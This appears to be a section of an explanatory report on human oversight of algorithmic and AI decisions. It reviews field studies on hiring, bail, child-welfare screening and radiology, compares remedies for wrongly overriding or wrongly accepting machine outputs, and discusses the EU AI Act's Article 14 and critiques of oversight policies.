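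Screening programmes can partly solve this problem by waiting. Doctors don't biopsy a woman whose mammogram looks clear, but a cancer they missed may become apparent before her next appointment. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. The trial is good evidence for giving radiologists AI support, but it had no group in which the AI read alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions.

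### Managers who overruled a hiring test

An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that filled jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but still let managers hire whom they liked. Half of the workers who had left had stayed no more than 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than expected under the firms' earlier practices.

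Hoffman and colleagues looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose tenure was about 6% shorter, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Managers who made more exceptions didn't seem to hire faster workers either, although only about a quarter of hires had output data.

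Applicants who were never hired have no job outcomes to compare, so Hoffman and colleagues used applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than that yellow applicant, a difference that could easily be chance. Applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicant. The comparison is imperfect because the firm did eventually choose these applicants, so they may have been better than those it never hired.

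The data also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The main result held when there were at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely. But because the study compares managers who overruled the test often with managers who did so rarely, it suggests that many exceptions were mistakes but does not show whether a firm would do best with no exceptions.

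### Judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, come closer to comparing people with the machine alone. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, both of which Angelova and colleagues call misconduct.

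A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. The comparison therefore reflects how well the judge tells safe defendants from risky ones rather than how strict the judge is.

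Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Judges working the same kind of shift got much the same mix of defendants, more or less at random, but some released nearly everyone. Those lenient judges' records come close to showing what happens when a whole group goes free. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups of defendants with risk scores below different cutoffs.

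Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, the figure mentioned earlier, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The second estimate is much less precise, with a standard error of 14 points. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Misconduct was more common among the defendants the judges released (15.9%) than it would have been if they had released everyone (an estimated 14.7%). Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. The number who committed misconduct would have risen from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants.

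These results depend on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what is assumed about the detained defendants. A more cautious estimate, which used the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that point, still put the share at 87% or more.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't explain all of the variation between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. It would be hard for a court to let only the skilled judges override, because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. Neither years of experience nor how often a judge overrode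 the algorithm predicted who was skilled. Past work in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that did, and judges who had it were less likely to be in the skilled group.

### Screeners who saw through wrong scores

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which calls about child abuse and neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. The county later found that some data had reached the tool wrongly, often as zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

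After the tool arrived, staff investigated a larger share of the high-risk reports and a smaller share of the low-risk ones, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate these. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

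De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided the problem of selective labels by comparing the displayed score with the recalculated one, which existed for every report, whether or not anyone had investigated it. The drawback is that a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the tool would have shown with the right data. The study shows that staff often noticed the effects of bad data, but not that they could predict better than the tool when it was working, or that families fared better because staff could overrule it. Investigations offer some further support, though only for the reports that staff chose to pursue. Among these reports, when the displayed score was 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

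These were unusually favourable conditions for catching errors. Staff had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. A new recruit who had only worked with the score might catch fewer errors.

### Splitting the work instead of sharing it

Radiologists also have information that an AI lacks, such as the patient's history, and Agarwal and colleagues found that they performed better with it. But the AI's predictions did not help on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

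Giving the AI too little weight matters most when its prediction conflicts with the radiologist's reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the radiologist's own reading puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, and that the AI's prediction is nine times as likely for a patient who has the disease as for one who doesn't. If the two are independent, the odds rise to 9 to 4, and the radiologist should change their mind. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9 (the square root, because evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale). That makes the odds 3 to 4, so they still think the patient is more likely not to have the disease.

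Wrongly treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's reading matters most when the two agree. Suppose the radiologist's reading puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction alone would also be worth a factor of 4. If the two were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1. But if both are based on the same shadow, the prediction may add only a factor of 1.5, making the correct odds 6 to 1. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent but also gives it too little weight might multiply by 2 and get 8 to 1, which is nearly right by accident. Training that only persuaded this radiologist to give the AI its full weight would move them to 16 to 1 and make them far too confident.

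Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Another invented example shows why. An AI is confident about 60 of 100 scans and correct on 95% of them, but correct on only 60% of the other 40. A radiologist is correct on 80% of both groups.

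| Who decides | Right on the 60 confident scans | Right on the other 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Radiologist alone | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 51 | 30 | 81 |
| AI takes the 60, radiologist takes the 40 | 57 | 32 | 89 |

The assisted radiologist in this example overrides too many good predictions on the first group and follows too many bad ones on the second. Splitting the scans avoids both errors and leaves the radiologist 40 scans to read instead of 100. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would do at least as well as the split, so the case for splitting depends on how badly people combine evidence in practice.

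Splitting works only if someone can tell in advance which cases suit the machine. Nobody would look at the 60 scans, so if the AI got worse, as the one in the heart-sound experiment did, the clinic would have to find out some other way, such as having radiologists read a random sample. The law may also require a person to review every case.

There is little direct evidence on how well dividing work between people and AI performs. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave them separate parts of the task. On average, the combination beat the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some AI systems already handle whole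 cases alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its results. It caught 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without.

### What an overseer can add

The skilled judges in the bail study seem to have used information that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate each judge's decisions from the data that the first had used. If a judge does better than the imitation, the improvement must come from something outside those data. The skilled judges did better than their imitations and the other judges did worse, although both groups overrode the first algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data.

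Having extra information was therefore not enough. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant, released before trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. An overseer who talks to the person concerned, as the hotline staff did, may have more information to base a decision on.

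An overseer without extra information can also improve decisions if they make different mistakes from the machine. Suppose the machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the overseer, working alone, would get 20% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the overseer would get about 40 of the machine's 50 errors right. If the same features mislead them both, so that the overseer would also get about 80% of those 50 cases wrong, they could correct only about 10. Even with independent mistakes, the overseer would get about 190 of the machine's 950 correct cases wrong, so to meet the break-even condition they have to recognize when their own judgment is unreliable.

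People learn that from feedback, and selective labels deprive overseers of feedback just as they deprive researchers of data. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a detained one who would have caused no trouble. This could teach judges to detain too many people, even if they follow results closely. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may not have seen how their exceptions turned out either. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how long their hires stay, or tying their pay to it, but did not test either idea.

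Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions much. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the vote.

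## What reduces each error, and at what cost to the other

Many remedies for poor oversight work like the election pressure on judges. They persuade people to accept more or fewer of a machine's outputs without helping them choose better, so they reduce one error by increasing the other. To tell whether a remedy has improved sensitivity instead, researchers must measure wrong overrides (*u*), wrong acceptances (*o*) and final accuracy, but many studies measure only one or two of these.

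### Letting people adjust a forecast

One well-tested way to reduce algorithm aversion is to give people a little control over the algorithm's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

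In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, so the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. People who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors on average, but only because more of them used the model. Their adjustments often made its forecasts worse.

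Letting people adjust the model's forecasts also made them more willing to use it unchanged later. In a further experiment, 30% of those who could adjust the first ten forecasts chose to use the model unchanged for the next ten, compared with 12% of those who had no control in the first round.

Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's choices and the size of their errors, not *u* and *o*, but limiting adjustments has an obvious drawback for an overseer. Someone who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can't do much harm to a good one, but also can't correct one that is off by 40. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments improved the forecasts and their small ones did not, so a tight limit would have prevented the adjustments that helped.

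Limiting how many forecasts people can change, rather than how much they can change each one, leaves room for large corrections. But when Dietvorst and colleagues tried this with forecasts of airline passengers, participants did no better than those who couldn't change any forecasts. People in the study had little information that the model lacked, whereas a supply-chain expert may know about a promotion that isn't in the data.

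### Showing the machine's workings and its record

People might also accept a model more readily if they could see how it works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. Half saw plots of how each factor, such as temperature, changed the model's prediction. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% chose it with the plots and 60% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

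People who saw the plots were off by 109 bikes on average, compared with 116 for the others. This difference wasn't significant either, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from this kind of transparency, but not a small one. Participants saw the plots only once, before they started, and may not have studied them.

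People who use a model more do not necessarily oversee it well. A third group in the same experiment saw every prediction and could change it freely. Their forecasts were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with about 80 for the model. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, although luck probably helped some of them over only 20 forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues did not report how often people changed good predictions or kept bad ones.

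A record of the machine's accuracy is an even simpler form of transparency, but it doesn't reliably increase acceptance. In the 2015 forecasting experiments, seeing the model's results reduced acceptance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites experiments by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept an AI's advice after reading any accuracy figure, whether "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate". But in the heart-sound trial, an advertised accuracy of 96% seems to have made doctors more willing to defer.

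An AI's track record can help overseers set a sensible threshold for accepting its outputs, but it doesn't show which outputs are wrong. If the record leads overseers to accept more outputs, they will also accept more wrong ones.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

An explanation concerns a particular output, so it could help people tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested this with more than 1,500 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the recommendation.

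Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with the confidence score alone and 88% accurate when the AI also explained its answer. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so *u* fell and *o* rose.

Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by 5 percentage points on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes may have been easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw these mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

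Bansal and colleagues also tested an AI that gave reasons for its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting a wrong recommendation improves accuracy only if the person can then find the right answer.

Romeo and Conti (2025) similarly concluded, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions. Across the 35 studies they reviewed, with 19,774 participants, complicated explanations gave people more to process, and very simple ones could mislead them. In one study, coloured maps showing where an AI had found something suspicious helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to diagnose disease that wasn't there. The review is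 a poor guide to *u*, however, because it included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, in which a remedy could cause many wrong overrides without anyone counting them.

Explanations seem more useful when they make checking easier, because people then have more reason to check. Suppose software flags an invoice as wrong. If it also highlights the duplicated line, a clerk can confirm the mistake in seconds instead of adding up the whole invoice. A paragraph about the software's general method would make the flag sound more credible without making it easier to check.

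Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). When a task was hard to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. Larger bonuses for doing the task well also reduced wrong acceptance. They conclude that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". The abstract gives results for wrong acceptance but not for wrong override, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected more correct answers.

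### Making people think before they defer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient and picked another. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. Results for the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

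| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient when it was wrong (*o*) | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced wrong acceptance, but overall accuracy barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues did not report *u* separately, but these averages imply that it rose from about 28% to 33%.[^5] Per 100 meals, forcing led to about five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where the AI was right. The estimate is rough, because a small error in either overall figure would change it noticeably.

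The trade-off would be worse with a more accurate AI. If the AI had been wrong 5% of the time and the two effects had stayed the same, forcing would have gained about one right answer per 100 meals and lost about five. In practice, the effects would probably change too.

Asking people to answer first doesn't always reduce *o* either. It did not help the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Romeo and Conti describe a medical study in which doctors who answered first tended to stick to their own view when the AI disagreed, but later trusted it too much when it had agreed with them.

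People also dislike being slowed down. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion at once. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped people more if they said they enjoyed hard thinking, but it also lowered that group's trust in the AI and wish to use it. Staff who can choose their own settings may therefore switch the safeguard off.

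### Warnings, training and responsibility

Warnings take much less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to classify invented tissue samples as having more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples. Students who had read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read neither misclassified 29%.

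Vicente and Matute recommend stating the risk of error rather than the accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The evidence is stronger that a warning about errors can help compared with no information, and the warning did not measurably increase errors when the AI was right. Knowing the error rate was not enough, since students who had read neither figure guessed it most accurately, at 22%, yet made the most mistakes on the ten samples.

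A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had less consistent results. In a second experiment, with 198 people, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, while those who did not read it misclassified about 30%. In a third, with 243 people, the rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, which was not a significant difference. People who did the task without AI misclassified 4% of the same samples.

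The task was easy enough for people to spot almost every mistake by looking, which may be why warnings did not visibly lead them to override more correct outputs. If the AI's correct outputs also looked doubtful, an overseer might respond to a warning by overriding more of them. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with harder samples and measure both errors.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether practice with feedback helps people who can't judge their own ability or the machine's. Overall, the practice had no significant effect on accuracy or on how well people chose when to follow the AI. In the study, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions with an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Between the sets, half the participants had a short tutorial that gave the correct answers to four practice questions and explained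 why any wrong choice was wrong.

The tutorial seemed to help some people and harm others. The table shows how often people made the right choice when they and the AI first disagreed, grouped by how they had judged their own performance on the first six questions.

| People who had the tutorial | Switched to the AI's right answer, before and after | Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong, before and after |
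|---|---|---|
| Had overrated themselves | 24% → 36% | 29% → 52% |
| Had underrated themselves | 68% → 45% | 72% → 30% |

He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done made people in the second group feel superior to the AI. But luck could produce the same pattern. Someone who happened to do unusually well on the first six questions was more likely to have underrated themselves, and would probably do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. The reverse applies to people who did unusually badly. Comparing both groups with similar people who had no tutorial would show how much of the change luck caused.

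The order in which trainees see a machine's strengths and weaknesses also matters. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. This suggests that a training course that shows only the machine's failures could reduce *o* by teaching people to override too much.

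Teaching people about the subject may be more promising than teaching them about the AI. In another experiment in the review, non-experts who received relevant background knowledge relied less on an AI's wrong predictions. The emissions study also suggests this.

Telling people that they are responsible is less effective. In a personnel selection study that Romeo and Conti summarise, people who checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling them that the AI might be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. Mosier and colleagues also failed to improve pilots' performance by making them feel more accountable. The selection study measured checking and decision quality, so it shows little about how responsibility affects each error. Fear of blame might even increase *u* if people get into more trouble for approving a mistake than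 for delaying good work.

### Planting errors

An organisation can also plant known errors among a machine's real outputs and see which ones reviewers catch. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors to find out whether people accept a language model's answer because it is right or because it is well written. In everyday work, planted errors let the organisation measure what share a reviewer misses, which it can't do with real errors because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

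Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs a week, of which 10 are wrong, and a manager adds 20 planted errors. If the reviewer accepts 8 of the 20, the estimate of *o* is 40%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. After ten weeks and 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%. To estimate *u*, someone would also have to check a sample of the outputs the reviewer overrode.

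The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. People in the emissions study caught 82% of typos, so a manager who planted only typos would have estimated *o* at 18%, even if most of the machine's real errors were the harder type that people usually missed. If a reviewer accepts a planted error, somebody also has to remove it before it does harm.

Planting errors both measures and changes the reviewer's behaviour. In this example, it raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to about 3%. Research on rare targets suggests that the reviewer will then override more readily, so *o* should fall and *u* should rise. The estimate of *o* therefore applies only while the planting continues. If the manager also tells reviewers which planted errors they missed, the reviewers get practice that a reliable machine rarely provides, which could improve their sensitivity.

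### Confidence scores and dividing up the cases

A machine's confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the machine is right, so that 80% of the outputs with a score of 80% are correct. A calibrated score can improve sensitivity because it shows which outputs deserve a closer look. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's poorly calibrated scores before using them. Their experiment used 50 beer reviews, and seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident.

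People who saw the AI's recommendations and scores judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. But every group with AI help saw the scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores helped. In the meal experiment, people who saw a warning when the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only its explanation.

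Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants said they trusted the AI whenever its confidence was above a threshold, usually between 80% and 100%. A rule like this saves effort, but anyone who follows it accepts every mistake the AI makes above that threshold.

A designer can also use the score to show advice only when the machine is confident. With the beer reviews, the advice people saw would then be right 24 times out of 25. They would learn to accept almost all of it, which would reduce *u*, but they would be poorly prepared to notice a confident mistake. They would also learn that no advice means a difficult case, which is useful as long as the scores are reliable.

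The other option is to let the machine alone decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. If people still saw its advice on the cases sent to them, they would find it wrong in 7 out of 25. They would have good reason to check it and plenty of errors to practise on, but they would also overestimate how often it fails overall. If they later had to review its confident outputs, they might override far too many.

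None of these experiments tested either option, but the beer reviews allow a rough estimate for the second. If people working alone were as accurate on the 25 uncertain reviews as on the full set, they would get about 20.5 right. Adding the 24 that the AI got right among the other 25 gives 89% overall. That matches the accuracy of people who reviewed all 50 with the AI's help, but people would review only half as many. The real figure could be lower, since reviews that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people.

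Under both options, people should still regularly judge a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the machine's answer, to check that its scores remain reliable.

### The remedies compared

The table groups the remedies by whether they mainly move the override threshold or improve sensitivity. Where nobody has measured an effect, it gives the likely direction.

| Mainly changes | Remedy | Wrong override (*u*) | Wrong acceptance (*o*) | Final accuracy |
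|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Small adjustments to forecasts | Not measured, but fewer people reject the model | Not measured; tight limits prevent large corrections | Better when the model beats the person |
| Threshold | Accuracy records | Rises or falls, depending on what people believed before | Moves the other way | Better if the record corrects a false belief |
| Threshold | Explanations that only persuade | Falls | Rises | No significant change |
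| Threshold | Planted errors without feedback | Probably rises | Probably falls | Depends on the machine's error rate |
| Both, perhaps | Cognitive forcing | Probably rises a little | Fell in the meal experiment, but not in the heart-sound trial | No significant change |
| Sensitivity, if errors are easy to see | Warnings about errors | No measurable rise in an easy task | Fell in two experiments out of three | Better on wrong outputs in those two |
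| Sensitivity | Explanations that make checking cheaper | Unclear | Falls | Probably better |
| Sensitivity | Knowledge of the subject | Probably falls | Falls | Probably better |
| Sensitivity | Calibrated confidence scores | Should fall | Should fall | Probably better, but not isolated |
| No clear effect | Plots of the model's workings, short tutorials, stressing responsibility | No clear change | No clear change | No significant change where measured |

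### Choosing a remedy when people override too much

Suppose a designer's logs cover 10,000 outputs, of which 500 were wrong. Reviewers overrode 20% of the right outputs and accepted only 10% of the wrong ones (*o*). The designer should first check the 10% figure by planting realistic errors, because logs include a missed error only if somebody found it later. If reviewers accept about 10 of 100 planted errors, *o* really is low.

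Warnings and cognitive forcing would be poor choices here because they target the error that is already rare. The designer could instead show reviewers how accurate the machine is and how few of their overrides were justified (450 out of 2,350, or 19%). If this persuaded them to override only 1% of correct outputs, and their sensitivity stayed the same (*d′* of about 2.12), they would catch 42% of the wrong ones.

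Another option is to send every overridden output to a second reviewer and let the override stand only if that person independently agrees. The table's figures hold if the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first, the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, and, as before, every wrong override replaces a right output with a wrong one.

| Option | Missed errors | Wrong overrides | Total harm if both count equally | Total harm if a missed error counts 20 times as much |
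|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Reviewers as they are | 50 | 1,900 | 1,950 | 2,900 |
| Reviewers override less | 290 | 95 | 385 | 5,895 |
| Second reviewer checks overrides | 95 | 380 | 475 | 2,280 |

If the two errors do equal harm, the designer should persuade reviewers to override less. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a wrong override, persuading them to override less would roughly double the harm, and a second reviewer is the better choice, though this requires 2,350 extra checks. Two reviewers with the same training may share many mistaken doubts, so the designer should first test the second review on a few hundred overrides and count how many of the wrong ones the second reviewer reverses.

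[^5]: When the AI's suggestion was shown at once, people found the right ingredient in 56% of all meals and in 8% of the quarter where the AI was wrong. They therefore found it in (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08)/0.75 = 72% of the meals where the AI was right. The same calculation for cognitive forcing gives 67%.

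## What laws and organisations expect of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no limit on how many errors they may miss or how many correct outputs they may override.

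### Article 14 of the AI Act

Most of Article 14 concerns the *provider*, which develops the system, rather than the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text as of 27 July 2026. The table summarises what overseers must be able to do under that text and adds which error each ability could reduce.

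| What the overseer must be able to do | Error it could reduce |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies | Both |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Wrong acceptance |
| Interpret its output correctly | Both |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Wrong acceptance |
| Halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar | Wrong acceptance |

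The second requirement names automation bias, but the article does not mention algorithm aversion or the danger of overriding a correct output. The article's stated aim is to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a doctor who rejects a correct AI diagnosis also puts a patient's health at risk. A regulator could therefore interpret the article as also concerned with wrong overrides, but a provider working through its list of requirements would have no reason to test for them.

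The article also requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not change what they do, since general warnings about AI errors reduced how often people wrongly accepted AI advice in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments but did not clearly do so in another. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the uneven way the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review in an hour.

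Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each person would confirm 20% of false matches and reject 10% of true ones. If they judge independently, 4% of false matches would pass both checks, but 19% of true matches would fail at least one. That trade-off is worthwhile if a false match could lead to the detention of an innocent person. However, the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

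None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

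It is not yet clear how regulators will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, regulators can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers attended a course. The physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had also attended a course, so only an experiment would have revealed the problem.

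### The case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably judge an algorithm's outputs and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't.

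Green's second objection is that these policies can do harm even when the overseer does nothing. A government agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor then have less reason to fix the algorithm, and when it fails, much of the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of catching the mistake.

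Instead, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would review this case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. For example, a court that wanted judges to check a risk score would first need evidence that judges can tell the score's good recommendations from its bad ones.

Some people can oversee algorithms. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County often noticed when a software fault had produced a wrong score, and about one in ten of the judges in the bail study did better than the algorithm. Green's proposal doesn't depend on everyone being bad at oversight. If some overseers are good at the job and most are not, an agency has even more reason to find out whether its own overseers are good at it.

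The proposal's main drawback is delay. While an agency gathers evidence, it keeps making decisions the old way, which leaves people worse off if the algorithm would have done better. Rejecting a good algorithm for lack of evidence is like wrongly overriding it in every case at once. The agency could reduce this harm by running the algorithm alongside its existing process without using the output, though some outcomes would still be missing because of selective labels.

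### The case for human review

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may want to put their case to a person who can explain the decision and change it. Being able to challenge a decision this way is usually called *contestability*, and it doesn't require anyone to review every output.

Reviewing only contested decisions can also make a mediocre reviewer useful. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 60% of wrong outputs and overrode 10% of right ones, raised the number of errors from 50 to 115 by checking all 1,000 outputs. If people instead appeal against half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, the reviewer sees 25 wrong decisions and about 48 right ones, corrects 15 and wrongly overrides about 5, which leaves 40 errors. Errors fall even though the reviewer is no more accurate, because appeals raise the share of wrong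 decisions among the cases reviewed.

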